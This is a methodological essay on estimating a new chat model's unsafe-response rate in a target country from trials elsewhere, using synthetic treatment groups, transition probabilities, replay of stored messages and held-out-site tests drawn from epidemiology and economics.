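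Two sources are sometimes enough to refute the assumption, as Cinelli and Pearl (2020) show in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*. In their example, Los Angeles and Chicago run trials of Russian roulette. Mortality rises from 1% to 17.5% in Los Angeles and from 10% to 25% in Chicago. Only one pair of transition probabilities fits both trials. With that pair, the game kills a sixth of those who would otherwise have lived and saves nobody who would otherwise have died. If Chicago's mortality had been 5% without the game and still 25% with it, fitting both trials would require 203% of the people who would have died anyway to die when they played. That is impossible, so the two cities could not share the same transition probabilities.

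A source can lie on the line even if its transition probabilities differ from those of the other sources. Nigeria would also have a candidate rate of 3.94% if the candidate repeated only 3% of the current model's failures there and failed in 4% of the other conversations. This wouldn't affect the prediction for Kenya, because the calculation uses only the overall rates. The prediction does require Kenya to lie on the line, and the transition probabilities are mainly a reason to expect that it does.

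### Where the estimate goes wrong

Kenya can be off the line even when every source country is on it. Suppose the candidate still repeats half of the current model's failures in Kenya but fails in 3% of the other conversations there instead of 1%, perhaps because its new browsing tool handles Kenyan websites badly. The true rate is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 3% = 6.76%. None of the company's data has changed, so the mix still matches the control arm perfectly and the estimate is still 4.92%. More source countries or conversations wouldn't reveal the problem, because a perfect match supports only the mixture assumption and provides no evidence about how the candidate behaves in Kenya.

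A company can at least see the problem when the target lies outside the range of the sources. If the current model's rate in Kenya is 14%, the candidate's true rate there is 0.14 × 50% + 0.86 × 1% = 7.86%. With non-negative weights, the closest match puts all the weight on India, where the current model's rate is 10%, and gives an estimate of 5.90%. The four-point gap in the control arms is a warning sign, as a similar gap was for New Hampshire in the study of California's tobacco programme.

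Negative weights would close that gap. Weights of −0.5 on Brazil and 1.5 on India make the control arms match 14% exactly and give the correct estimate of 7.86%. This extends the line beyond the last source, where there is no trial evidence that it stays straight. It also doubles the sampling error from the treatment arms, compared with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Zhang and colleagues allow both versions, but non-negative weights that sum to one did better in their test on real trials.

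If the current model never fails, the data provide almost no basis for choosing weights. Every control arm then has an unsafe rate of zero, so every set of weights that sums to one matches Kenya perfectly. This does no harm if the transition assumption is true, because the candidate must then have the same unsafe rate in every country, and any weights will give that rate. But if the candidate's rates are 0.5% in Brazil and 4% in India, the assumption is false, and the estimate for Kenya can be anything from 0.5% to 4%, depending on which weights the software happens to return.

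Very rare failures cause nearly the same problem. If the current model's failure rates are 0.02% in Brazil, 0.10% in India and 0.08% in Kenya, samples of 10,000 conversations would contain on average 2, 10 and 8 unsafe ones, and chance could put Kenya's count above India's or even below Brazil's. The weights would then mostly reflect luck. A company with a fairly safe current model should look for an outcome that varies more, such as a severity score or the share of conversations that come close to breaking a rule, as long as the transition assumption is believable for that outcome.

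### Estimating the weights

Solving for w takes one line of algebra when the outcome is yes or no and there are no user traits to account for. It takes more work if the grader gives each conversation a severity score or the weights have to vary with users' traits.

The mix has to reproduce the whole spread of scores, not just the average. Suppose half of Kenyan conversations score 0 and half score 10. A country where every conversation scores 5 has the same average, but if the candidate goes wrong mainly in conversations that would have scored 10, the two countries will have very different results.

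Zhang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far the distribution of the score in a mix is from its distribution in Kenya. The discrepancy is the largest gap between a function's average in the mix and its average in Kenya, across a very large family of smooth functions of the score. The functions are limited in size, because otherwise multiplying one by ten would make its gap ten times larger. With a suitable family, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

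The conditional version makes this comparison among users with particular traits. Few users share exactly the same age and history, so the estimator also uses data from users with similar traits, giving the most weight to the most similar.

Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. A kernel, which is a formula for how alike two scores are, turns the squared discrepancy into

d(x, w) = wᵀA(x)w − 2wᵀb(x) + constant.

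Here w is the list of weights, A(x) is a table of how similar the control outcomes are in each pair of sources, and b(x) lists how similar each source's control outcomes are to the target's. The term with b(x) gives more weight to sources that resemble Kenya, and the term with A(x) keeps two nearly identical sources from both counting in full. Finding the weights that minimise d(x, w) is a quadratic programme. A computer can solve it easily, even when the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, because every local minimum is also a global one. Without those conditions, the best weights are A(x)⁻¹b(x).

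That last formula doesn't work for safety evaluations that score each outcome as safe or unsafe if there are three or more sources. A(x) then has no inverse, because more than one set of weights matches equally well. The company could use just two sources, but then it couldn't check whether the relationship is a straight line. It would do better to fit a line through all the sources' rates and read off the value at Kenya's current rate. If the fit accounts for how precise each source's rate is, this gives the least noisy of the matching combinations.

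When the company solves the problem separately for each kind of user, the weights can change sharply between similar users. Brazil might get a weight of 0.7 for users aged 30 and 0.1 for users aged 31, purely because of noise. Zhang and colleagues smooth the weights by building each one from a small set of smooth curves and choosing the combination with the lowest average discrepancy across the target's users. They let the number of curves grow slowly with the sample size, so that the weights can follow finer detail when there is enough data. Good curves are hard to choose when there are many traits. For their real data, which had seven traits, they used only the unsmoothed weights.

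The remaining step uses the treatment arms. For each source, the company fits a curve gᵢ(x) that predicts the outcome under the candidate from users' traits. It then combines the curves with the weights for every Kenyan user in its sample:

estimate = average of Σ wᵢ(x) × gᵢ(x) over the target sample.

The 95% confidence interval has the usual form,

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V / n),

where n is the number of records in all the data sets together. The variance V has to allow for errors in the weights as well as in the fitted curves. In the example with Brazil and India, 10,000 conversations in each arm and another 10,000 in Kenya would give an interval of about 4.4% to 5.4%. Roughly half of the variance comes from the control arms and the Kenyan sample, which determine the weights. A company that treated 0.25 and 0.75 as known would therefore report too narrow an interval.

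Zhang and colleagues derive the interval for large samples and smoothed weights, and they consider the same derivation extremely difficult for unsmoothed weights. They also treat the records as independent, so a company that counted twenty conversations by one user as twenty separate records would overstate its precision. The interval is also valid only if the transition assumption is true. In the case where Kenya's true rate was 6.76%, an interval of 4.4% to 5.4% would not contain it.

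### Where the transition assumption came from

The idea began in epidemiology, as an answer to the question of whether to carry over a ratio or a difference. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, describe a trial in which a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%. In the target population, the risk without the drug is 10%. Carrying over the risk ratio gives a risk of 15% with the drug. This would mean the drug harms 5.6% of the people who would otherwise have been fine, compared with 1% in the trial, just because the target population has a higher risk without the drug. If the drug harms 1% of such people in both populations, the target population's risk with the drug is 10.9%.

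Huitfeldt and colleagues defined two transition probabilities. One is the share of people with a bad outcome if untreated who would also have it if treated, and the other is the share of people with a good outcome if untreated who would keep it if treated. Predictions from these probabilities always stay between 0% and 100%, while predictions from a ratio or a difference may fall outside that range. With the same two probabilities, a treatment can raise risk in one population and lower it in another. If a treatment prevents 95% of bad outcomes but causes them in 1% of people who would otherwise have had a good outcome, it roughly doubles the risk in a population where 0.5% would have a bad outcome without it, and cuts the risk by about three quarters where 5% would.

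A single trial doesn't reveal both probabilities unless the treatment never harms anyone or never helps anyone. This assumption is plausible for many side effects but not for the heart drug amiodarone, which prevents irregular heartbeats in some patients and causes them in others. It also fails for an AI model that fixes some failures and introduces others.

Cinelli and Pearl avoided the one-direction condition by using a second trial, which supplies a second equation. They also worked out how much a company could learn from one trial. In the invented example, the Indian trial alone would put Kenya's rate between 4.7% and 6.0%, while the Brazilian trial alone would put it between 1.9% and 7.9%. The Indian trial gives a narrower range because India's rate under the current model is much closer to Kenya's.

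### Pairs of outcomes that nobody sees together

The main objection to the transition assumption is that it concerns pairs of outcomes that a trial never observes. Each Indian user got either the current model or the candidate. A candidate rate of 5.90% could mean that the candidate repeats 59% of the current model's failures and adds none, or that it repeats none and fails in 6.6% of the other conversations. If nobody can see which is true in India, it is hard to see what grounds anyone could have for claiming that the same thing is true in Kenya. (With an AI model, replay may let a company observe some of these pairs.)

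Huitfeldt and colleagues answer that knowing how a treatment works can provide the grounds. They imagine an antibiotic that cures an infection only if the bacteria have a certain gene. The gene has no effect on patients who don't take the drug, and it is equally common in two populations because the same bacteria circulate in both. The antibiotic then saves the same share of the patients who would otherwise have died in each population, even if many more would have died in one than in the other.

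Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, extend this argument to drugs that cause harm. Penicillin triggers a severe allergic reaction only in people with a particular combination of susceptibilities. If that combination is equally common in two places and unrelated to the other causes of such reactions, penicillin harms the same share of people in both places who would otherwise have had no reaction. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) concludes that researchers should ask whether the factors that switch an effect on are equally common, which is more concrete than asking whether the effect is "the same size".

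The direction of the assumption matters too. In the invented example, the candidate repeats half of the current model's failures in both Brazil and India, but the current model would also have failed in 51% of the candidate's unsafe conversations in Brazil and 85% of them in India. If two populations start with different rates, the transition probabilities can rarely be constant in both directions. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that evolution can sometimes help determine which direction to assume is constant. A gene that is harmful only in combination with a drug can survive in a population that has never had the drug. Chat models have no such history, so a company would have to argue from what it changed between the two versions.

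Cinelli and Pearl accept that mechanisms can justify the assumption but want researchers to write the mechanism down and derive the assumption from it. Using the antibiotic example, they show that the transition probabilities can differ between two populations even when the gene is equally common in both, if some unrecorded factor affects both which bacteria people catch and how healthy they are. Huitfeldt and colleagues do require the gene to be unrelated to patients' underlying risk, but they state this in an appendix rather than where they present the example.

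Cinelli and Pearl also tested the approach on three trials of vitamin A for young children, two in Indonesia and one in Nepal. Without the supplement, 1.06% of children died in Aceh, 4.59% in West Java and 1.48% in the Nepalese district of Sarlahi. With it, 0.78% died in Aceh and 3.22% in West Java. A mix of 88% Aceh and 12% West Java matches the death rate in Sarlahi's control arm. The same mix of the treatment arms gives a predicted death rate of 1.07% with vitamin A, compared with the 1.05% observed in Sarlahi.

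The prediction is close, but the test was fairly easy because Sarlahi was already very similar to Aceh and vitamin A appears to cause almost no deaths. When a treatment only prevents bad outcomes, constant transition probabilities are equivalent to a constant risk ratio, and simply applying Aceh's ratio to Sarlahi gives 1.08%. The trials therefore don't show how well the method works for a treatment that both helps and harms.

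Cinelli and Pearl add a warning about the vitamin A trials that also applies to AI models. Vitamin A can prevent deaths from measles or diarrhoea but not from unrelated causes, so the share of deaths it prevents depends on what children in a place are dying of. The transition assumption fails if the mix of causes differs between populations. Similarly, a candidate might fix every failure caused by misreading slang but none caused by giving out the wrong helpline number. If each kind makes up half of the failures in Brazil and India, the candidate repeats 50% of failures there. If four fifths of Kenyan failures involve helplines, it repeats 80% of failures in Kenya, and the true rate there is 7.3% instead of 4.9%. Grading the two kinds of failure separately would solve this particular problem, since the candidate repeats all of the helpline failures and none of the slang failures in every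 country.

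## What changes when the treatment is an AI model

A patient takes either the old drug or the new one, so no trial can show what the same patient's result would have been with the other. A company, however, can send the same message to two chat models and read both responses. This removes the main obstacle to checking the transition assumption, but only for outcomes determined by the model's response alone.

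Suppose a Kenyan user asks how much of a medicine is safe to take. The company could record an unsafe outcome if the next response gives a dangerous dose, if a dangerous dose comes up anywhere in the conversation, or if the user takes too much. Once the user has sent the message, only the model affects the next response, but the user's decisions also affect the rest of the conversation and whether they take too much.

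### A single response

A model with fixed weights knows nothing about the user except what is in its input. The full input includes the messages so far, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), anything the service has stored about the user, and whatever the model's tools have returned. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, call such a system stateless: its output depends on the input and on internal randomness, but not on who is asking. Write r_a(h) for the probability that model a responds unsafely to the full input h. Then

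Pr(Y(a) = 1 | h, Brazil) = Pr(Y(a) = 1 | h, Kenya) = r_a(h).

Mean exchangeability holds for single responses if the company records the full input. Medical researchers can't rely on anything like this, because they never have a complete list of what affects a patient.

Weighting can't use this result directly, however. Hardly any two full inputs are identical, so most Kenyan messages have no exact counterpart in Brazil and overlap fails. The company has to group messages by a few recorded traits x, and the unsafe rate within a group is

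E[Y(a) | x, population] = Σ_h r_a(h) × Pr(h | x, population).

The r_a(h) terms are the same everywhere, but the mix of inputs within a group may vary. Suppose that, for health questions in English from users aged 18 to 25, the candidate responds unsafely to 5% of questions about doses and 1% of the rest. If doses make up 20% of these questions in Brazil and 60% in Kenya, the unsafe rates are 1.8% and 3.4%. If the company matched on age, language and broad topic, it would be wrong by almost a factor of two, even though the model treats any given message the same way in both countries. Age matters here only through what people write (or what the service has stored about them), so it is usually better to weight by features of the message than by features of the person.

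The argument also requires the grade to depend only on the text. Suppose the candidate tells a suicidal user to call 988, the American crisis line. A grader given only the transcript will mark this response the same way in Texas and in Nairobi, though the number is no use to someone in Nairobi. The unsafe rates then match even though the amount of harm differs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* treats this as a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement supports the meaning people give it, and cites toxicity labels that are affected by the writer's dialect. A grader that takes the country into account solves the problem, but then country has to be among the recorded traits.

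Finally, the company has to record inputs in the same way everywhere. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* illustrates the problem with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. When the researchers simulated a real drop in users' activity, weighting estimated the model's F1-score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. They then simulated a database fault that set the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero. Weighting was now off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change, because it counted active users whose activity had been set to zero as inactive. A chat company would make the same mistake if its Kenyan app filled in "English" whenever the language field was blank.

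### Whole conversations

The text of a conversation up to the model's first response doesn't determine how the user will react. Suppose the candidate refuses every first request for a dangerous dose but gives one to a quarter of the users who rephrase the request. If 10% of refused users in Brazil rephrase and 40% do in Kenya, the candidate gives a dangerous dose in 2.5% of these conversations in Brazil and 10% in Kenya, even though the opening messages could be identical. For mean exchangeability to hold, the company would have to record whatever makes people persist, which might be desperation, experience with chatbots or the lack of a nearby pharmacist.

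Replaying stored conversations doesn't solve this. If the current model tends to answer such requests straight away, its logs contain few second attempts, so the candidate's weakness will hardly show up in them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the general problem for training dialogue systems. Each response changes what the user writes next, so conversations stored from an old system follow a different distribution from those a new system would produce.

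The older model's responses can also influence the new model. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that call software functions, scores each turn with the correct earlier turns already in place. The paper warns that this can inflate scores on later turns, since the model may imitate the style of the earlier ones. A new model that picks up a conversation after five cautious responses from the older model might be cautious for the same reason.

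Another option is to keep the user's messages and have the candidate write every assistant reply. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays users' messages in this way to isolate the effect of a model's own earlier responses. The results hold only for that sequence of messages and don't capture how the user would have adapted to the candidate's replies. For example, a user may thank the assistant for an answer that the candidate never gave.

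A company could instead have another language model play the user, but the result then depends on how that model plays the part. In *TurnFlow* (2026), assistants passed the same 200 test cases 7 percentage points more often when fixed templates supplied the user's information than when a simulated user reacted to the assistant. Templates never forget a detail or phrase it oddly, which makes the assistant's task easier, and the researchers don't take the higher pass rate to mean that templates imitate users better.

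Some evidence suggests that all this matters less than one might fear. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns instead of one. However, the graders marked only the last response in each conversation, so the result is evidence about rates per response and is of little use for estimating how often a persistent user eventually gets what they want.

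### Effects on people

Two people can read the same response about a drug dose and act on it differently, for example if one checks the dose with a nurse and the other just takes it. The model's input contains almost no information about the differences between people that lead them to act differently.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied a milder effect, on skill. Participants solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, then similar puzzles alone. The assistant always had access to the best next move, so the quality of the underlying advice hardly varied. Participants who had reasoned aloud to the assistant did better on their own (a correlation of 0.36), and those who had asked it directly for the answer did worse (−0.22). These are correlations, and people who reason well may simply be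 more inclined to do it aloud. If these habits do affect later performance, a company would need to record them, as well as people's ages and tasks, before applying the result in another country. The study admitted only people who had passed a prompt-writing test, so it has no data on people who write poor prompts.

Jin and Syrgkanis show how to combine replay with an experiment on people. Replay shows what each model would write, and a small experiment that assigns models at random shows how people fare after reading it. If s(h, m) is the average outcome for people who sent input h and received response m, then the value of model a is

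average over inputs h of the average of s(h, m) over model a's responses to h.

The experiment can be small because the company only needs it to learn how to score a response. But s(h, m) averages over everything about the participants that the input doesn't reveal. To use Brazilian scores for Kenya, the company would have to assume that people who send the same input and get the same response fare equally well in both countries. That assumption would fail if half of the Brazilians told to visit a clinic went, but only a tenth of the Kenyans did because the clinic was a day's journey away. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem doesn't cover this kind of transport. It also covers only single rounds, because in a long exchange the user's hidden circumstances affect the model's input and therefore its response.

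Studies with real users tend to make cautious claims on this point. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs to estimate how different tools and styles would have performed at each turn, but does not claim an unbiased estimate of their long-term value.

### Running both models on the same messages

For single responses, replay gives the company the pairs of outcomes that a drug trial can't observe. In the earlier example, the candidate repeats half of the current model's failures and adds failures in 1% of the other cases. If the cases are responses instead of conversations, and the company runs both models on 10,000 stored messages from each country, it might get these counts.

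| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Current model fails | 200 | 1,000 |
| Both models fail | 100 | 500 |
| Only the candidate fails | 98 | 90 |

In both countries, the candidate repeats 50% of the failures and fails on 1% of the other messages. The trial arms alone cannot show this because they give only the overall rates. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that if two explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind won't help us tell which is right. Replay provides a different kind of observation. It also works with two countries, whereas checking whether the countries' rates fall on a straight line requires three.

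The company may then not need a synthetic treatment group. Zhang and colleagues introduce weights only because a trial can't reveal the transition probabilities. Since replay can reveal them, the company can apply the Brazilian probabilities of 50% and 1% directly to Kenya's current rate of 8%, which gives the same 4.92% as the weighted mix. This works even if Kenya's current rate is higher than every source country's, when weighting would require negative weights. The Brazilian sample contains only 200 failures, so the 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, but that moves the Kenyan prediction by only about 0.6 points.

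### Chance in the models' responses

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Suppose the candidate is an exact copy of the current model. In Brazil, 2% of messages make it fail every time and the rest never do. In India, every message has a 10% chance of making it fail. If the company runs the two copies independently, the second copy repeats all of the first one's failures in Brazil but only about 10% of them in India. The transition assumption then looks badly wrong, even though the models are identical.

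The apparent difference comes from how the company paired the runs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) let two models share the same random draws, in practice by running them with the same random seed. This changes how the responses are paired but not each model's failure rate. A copy of a model would then repeat every failure in both countries. The technique takes no extra computing time, and on standard benchmarks it led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. In its basic form, it requires the models to share a vocabulary of tokens (the pieces of text they generate), and Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to help most when the models are similar. Otherwise, the company can run each message many times with both models and compare the failure probabilities.

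A synthetic treatment group avoids this problem because it uses only each arm's overall rate. With the exact copy, the candidate's rates are 2% in Brazil and 10% in India, and the mix of the two that matches Kenya's 8% correctly predicts 8%. Applying India's independently paired rates to Kenya would give 10%. The proof behind the weights holds if at least one way of pairing the outcomes makes the transition probabilities equal across countries. A mismatch between independent runs is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't refute the weighted estimate.

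### The same candidate, different old failures

No pairing will help if the candidate fixes some kinds of old failure but not others and the mix of kinds differs between populations, as with slang and wrong helpline numbers. This can happen even when the failures it fixes are equally common everywhere. Suppose misread slang causes the current model to fail on 1% of messages in both Brazil and Kenya, while other causes add 1% in Brazil and 7% in Kenya. A candidate that fixes every slang failure and nothing else repeats 50% of the old failures in Brazil and 87.5% in Kenya. Applying Brazil's 50% to Kenya would predict a failure rate of 4% there, but the true rate is 7%.

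In the antibiotic argument of Huitfeldt and colleagues, a drug saves the same share of patients wherever a bacterial gene is equally common, provided the gene has no effect on patients who don't take the drug. Slang doesn't meet this condition because it was causing failures under the old model, so the example doesn't contradict the argument, even though slang failures were equally common in both countries. I expect the condition to fail often with AI, since developers train new models on the mistakes they saw in the old ones.

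The company can use replay to fix this. It can measure what share of each kind of failure the candidate repeats in the source countries, multiply that share by how often the current model fails in that way in Kenya, and add the results. This needs Kenyan failures graded by kind, but not the Kenyan messages themselves. In the slang example, the calculation is 1% × 0 + 7% × 100% = 7%, which is correct.

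New failures are harder to handle because the current model's record in Kenya contains no examples of them. If source replays show that the candidate's new failures occur mostly when it uses a browsing tool, the company can adjust for how often Kenyans make requests that need browsing. This adjustment would still miss failures that occur only on Kenyan websites.

### New versions, stored memories and users who learn

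Zhang and colleagues assume, as most causal methods do, that differences between versions of a treatment don't matter and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Drug makers can usually defend the first assumption, but chat companies often change the system prompt, the safety filters or the model itself between a trial and a release. Chou and colleagues list the model version among the things that affect whether an old result still applies, and want companies to keep a record of it. If Brazil's control arm ran an older version of the current model than Kenya uses, the weights will partly reflect the update instead of the users. The company can rerun the latest versions on its stored messages to evaluate single responses, but it would need a new trial to measure effects on people.

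The full-input argument still holds for a personalised service as long as the log includes everything the service has stored about the user. But the current model helped to produce those stored notes, by steering earlier conversations and perhaps by choosing what to save. After six months with the candidate, the same user would have different notes. Replay therefore shows how the candidate would behave on its first day, with notes inherited from the current model, and its behaviour may change as new notes accumulate. If the service also adjusts the model's weights for each user, there is no longer a single candidate to evaluate, and the same text can produce different risks for different users.

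Users also adapt. Chou and colleagues point out that some people get better at prompting a model, while others have a bad early experience and never return, even after the model improves. In a two-week trial, everyone is new to the candidate, whereas the Kenyan figures for the current model may come from people who have used it for a year. Adaptation can also spread between countries. If a Brazilian posts wording online that gets past the candidate's safeguards, Kenyans can use it the same day, which breaks the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Weighting the results of a short trial can't account for wording that nobody found during the trial.

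### When weighting is worth using

If the company has a representative sample of Kenyan messages and cares about single responses, it should run the candidate on those messages instead of weighting, which would add assumptions for no benefit. Running the candidate directly uses the right mix of inputs and the right model, so it needs neither mean exchangeability nor the transition assumption. The company must still assume that future messages will resemble the stored ones, and it must reproduce the live service, including its tools.

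Often the company can't replay the messages. OpenAI's study left out business customers, traffic from outside developers' software, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't allowed their data to be used to improve models. Those users form a target population in the sense used here, and they may well differ from the people who share their data. A company might still know how the current model performs with them. For example, an automated grader could count failures as they happen, after which the service deletes the text and keeps only the monthly totals. (If a customer will let the company run a grader on its servers, the company should ask to run the candidate there as well, because then it can replay the messages without ever seeing them.)

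The sensible method therefore depends on the outcome and on what the company has from Kenya.

| Outcome | Kenyan messages available | Only outcome rates under the current model available |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | Run the candidate on the messages | Measure transition rates by replay in the sources and apply them to the Kenyan rates |
| Whole conversation | Replay for the next response; a synthetic treatment group for the whole conversation | Synthetic treatment group from randomised trials |
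| Effect on a person | Replay, scored with a source experiment, if people react alike | Synthetic treatment group from randomised trials |

A synthetic treatment group is most useful in the lower two rows, where the company has to run trials with real users because no replay can reproduce their reactions. To build one, the company needs a record of the same outcome in Kenya under the current model. For an effect on people, that outcome could be the share of users who report in a follow-up survey that they acted on dangerous advice. The rates also have to vary enough between source countries to determine the weights, and Kenya's rate has to fall within their range.

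These are also the outcomes for which the company can't observe pairs. A user who has argued with the current model for ten minutes can't have the same argument afresh with the candidate, and a person who has taken an overdose can't go back and receive different advice. Like a medical researcher, the company then has to defend the transition assumption by explaining what changed between the models and why it should affect people in Kenya as it did people elsewhere. Source replays can show which responses changed, but not how people react to them.

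*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a rule that would make such gaps visible to a regulator. An institution would have to submit a "Validity Case" that states the exact claim it relies on, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and what follows if they fail, such as a narrower permitted use. The proposal builds on the EU AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to consider what their data measure, and on voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. Under such a rule, a replay of Kenyan messages could support a claim about how often the candidate's next response is unsafe, but a claim that the candidate harms fewer Kenyans would need evidence about what people did after reading the responses.

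## Simulations and trials with a site held out

The company can't confirm the transition assumption for Kenya before anyone there has used the candidate, but researchers can test the method where they can check the result. In a simulation, they invent the populations, so they know the true average. With real trials, they can hide one site's treatment arm, predict its average from the other sites and compare the prediction with the actual average. Zhang and colleagues tested the synthetic treatment group both ways. Larger projects in psychology and social policy have tested ordinary weighting.

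### A simulation built to satisfy the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues invented three source populations and one target. The control outcomes in every source came from the same three bell curves, mixed in different proportions. The target's control outcomes were a weighted mix of the sources', so the mixture assumption was true by construction. Treated outcomes came from untreated ones through a single formula,

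Y(1) = q₁Y(0) + q₂x + q₃xY(0) + noise,

with the same values of q₁, q₂ and q₃ in every population, so the transition assumption was true as well. They ran 100 rounds at each sample size and drew new values for every round.

With 4,000 people in each control arm, the synthetic treatment group missed the true average by a mean of 4.2%. Equal weights missed by 87.9%, and pooling the sources, which would be right under mean exchangeability, missed by 88.1%. With 2,000 people in each control arm, the synthetic treatment group's error rose to 9.0%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% or 94% of simulation rounds, about as often as they should. The algebra and the software therefore work when the assumptions are true, but a simulation of this kind can't test whether they are true in Kenya.

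The contrast with pooling is probably exaggerated too. Each error is a fraction of the true average, and the formula's values were as likely to be negative as positive, so the true average must have been close to zero in some rounds, making the fraction enormous. At the smallest sample size, pooling's error more than doubled, to 198%, with a spread of nearly 700%. But only the sample of target traits had shrunk, and the treatment arms that pooling relies on were as large as before. A few rounds with a true average near zero would explain the increase better than the smaller sample does.

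The simulated populations were also easy to tell apart. The centres of the bell curves were typically about 20 units apart, and each curve had a standard deviation of 1, so one person's outcome was usually enough to identify the curve it came from. A single safe conversation, however, is almost no help in telling whether it came from a country with an unsafe rate of 2% or 10%. To find weights of the same quality, the company would need far more data than the simulation used.

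### Microcredit in five countries

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on real data from trials of microcredit (small loans for poor households) collected by the economist Rachael Meager. They used the five countries whose trials had the most outcomes in common: Bosnia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. They took each country in turn as the target, hid its treatment arm, predicted that arm's average outcome from the other four countries, and compared the prediction with the hidden average.

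The table gives the mean squared error for each outcome, with the spread in brackets. Outcomes are measured in standard deviations, so a mean squared error of 0.018 means a prediction is typically off by about 0.13 standard deviations. "Temptation" is spending on goods such as alcohol and tobacco.

| Outcome | Synthetic treatment group, non-negative weights | Synthetic treatment group, unrestricted weights | Equal weights | Pooling |
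|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.018 (0.021) | 0.097 (0.130) | 0.020 (0.019) | 0.098 (0.140) |
| Consumption | 0.010 (0.014) | 0.019 (0.028) | 0.008 (0.011) | 0.025 (0.040) |
| Expenditures | 0.024 (0.042) | 0.397 (0.455) | 0.033 (0.041) | 0.033 (0.007) |
| Temptation | 0.009 (0.009) | 0.083 (0.178) | 0.010 (0.009) | 0.014 (0.017) |
| Revenues | 0.033 (0.036) | 0.366 (0.465) | 0.083 (0.086) | 0.986 (1.228) |

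With non-negative weights, the synthetic treatment group beat pooling on all five outcomes. But equal weights did nearly as well on profit and temptation, and better on consumption. For revenues, fitting each country's treatment arm separately and averaging the results equally cut the error from pooling's 0.986 to 0.083. Matching the control arms cut it further to 0.033, so about 95% of the gain over pooling came without matching.

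Even on revenues, the advantage over equal weights could be due to chance, because there are only five countries and the spreads are about as large as the errors. If the figures in brackets are standard deviations and the two sets of errors are independent, the gap of 0.050 is about 1.2 standard errors. The five outcomes also aren't independent tests, because a household business with high revenues tends to have high expenditures too.

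Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the outcomes by the mean and standard deviation of the control group. If they did this country by country, as their aim of making the trials comparable suggests, every control arm averaged zero before weighting, so equal weights would do well. The company can't rescale unsafe rates this way, because it uses the differences between 2%, 8% and 10% to find the weights.

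The comparison leaves out the simplest forecast, that treated households will have the same outcomes as untreated ones. If the loans had small average effects, it would be hard to make a more accurate forecast. The equivalent for Kenya is to assume that the candidate's unsafe rate will equal the current model's. A method that can't predict results in held-out countries more accurately than this assumption isn't worth using.

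To predict one outcome, Zhang and colleagues used the other four as traits, along with income, assets and whether the household already had a business. Credit could have changed those four outcomes, so a household whose revenues rose because of a loan may count as similar to one that had high revenues anyway. A company would make the same mistake if it matched conversations by length, since length depends partly on the model.

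### The same experiment at 65 sites

A much larger test of weighting comes from psychology. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The data came from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. The Pipeline project covered moral judgment, and Many Labs 1 covered well-known findings such as the effect of framing a choice as a gain or a loss.

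For each hypothesis, the researchers used every site as a source and every other site as a target. They used all the source's data but only the recorded traits of the target's participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then computed a 95% prediction interval for the result the target site had obtained, allowing for sampling error at both sites. If adjusting for traits were enough, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target site's result.

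Fewer of the adjusted intervals contained the target's result than expected, including those from the doubly robust estimator and from entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the source's average traits equal the target's. Some adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's result. The laboratories had tried to follow identical procedures, so a company whose app, filters or graders vary between countries can expect larger gaps.

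Trials of job training gave similar results. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Is it who you are or where you are?*, reanalysed trials of American welfare-to-work programmes with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. They reweighted every site to the same mix of 23 traits, including past earnings, number of children and schooling. If those traits caused the differences between sites, reweighting should have made the programmes' effects on employment much more alike. But by one measure, the traits explained about 10% of the variation between sites, and Jin and colleagues put the figure below 10%. The reweighting also cut the effective sample size by about 70%.

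The other 90% could come from unrecorded traits, local job markets or the way each office ran its programme, and the trials can't separate these. Differences in how the programme is run are less of a problem for AI, because a company can deploy the same model in every country, while a training programme depends on local staff. This helps most when evaluating single responses, because whether a user acts on dangerous advice depends on local circumstances, much as finding a job does.

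Differences in effect between sites can be much larger than the average effect. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) examines counselling programmes for French job seekers that raised employment by about 2 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of the effect across sites was 8 to 9 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, counselling would have lowered employment at roughly two sites in five, so even a perfect estimate of the average would often get the direction of the effect wrong at a new site.

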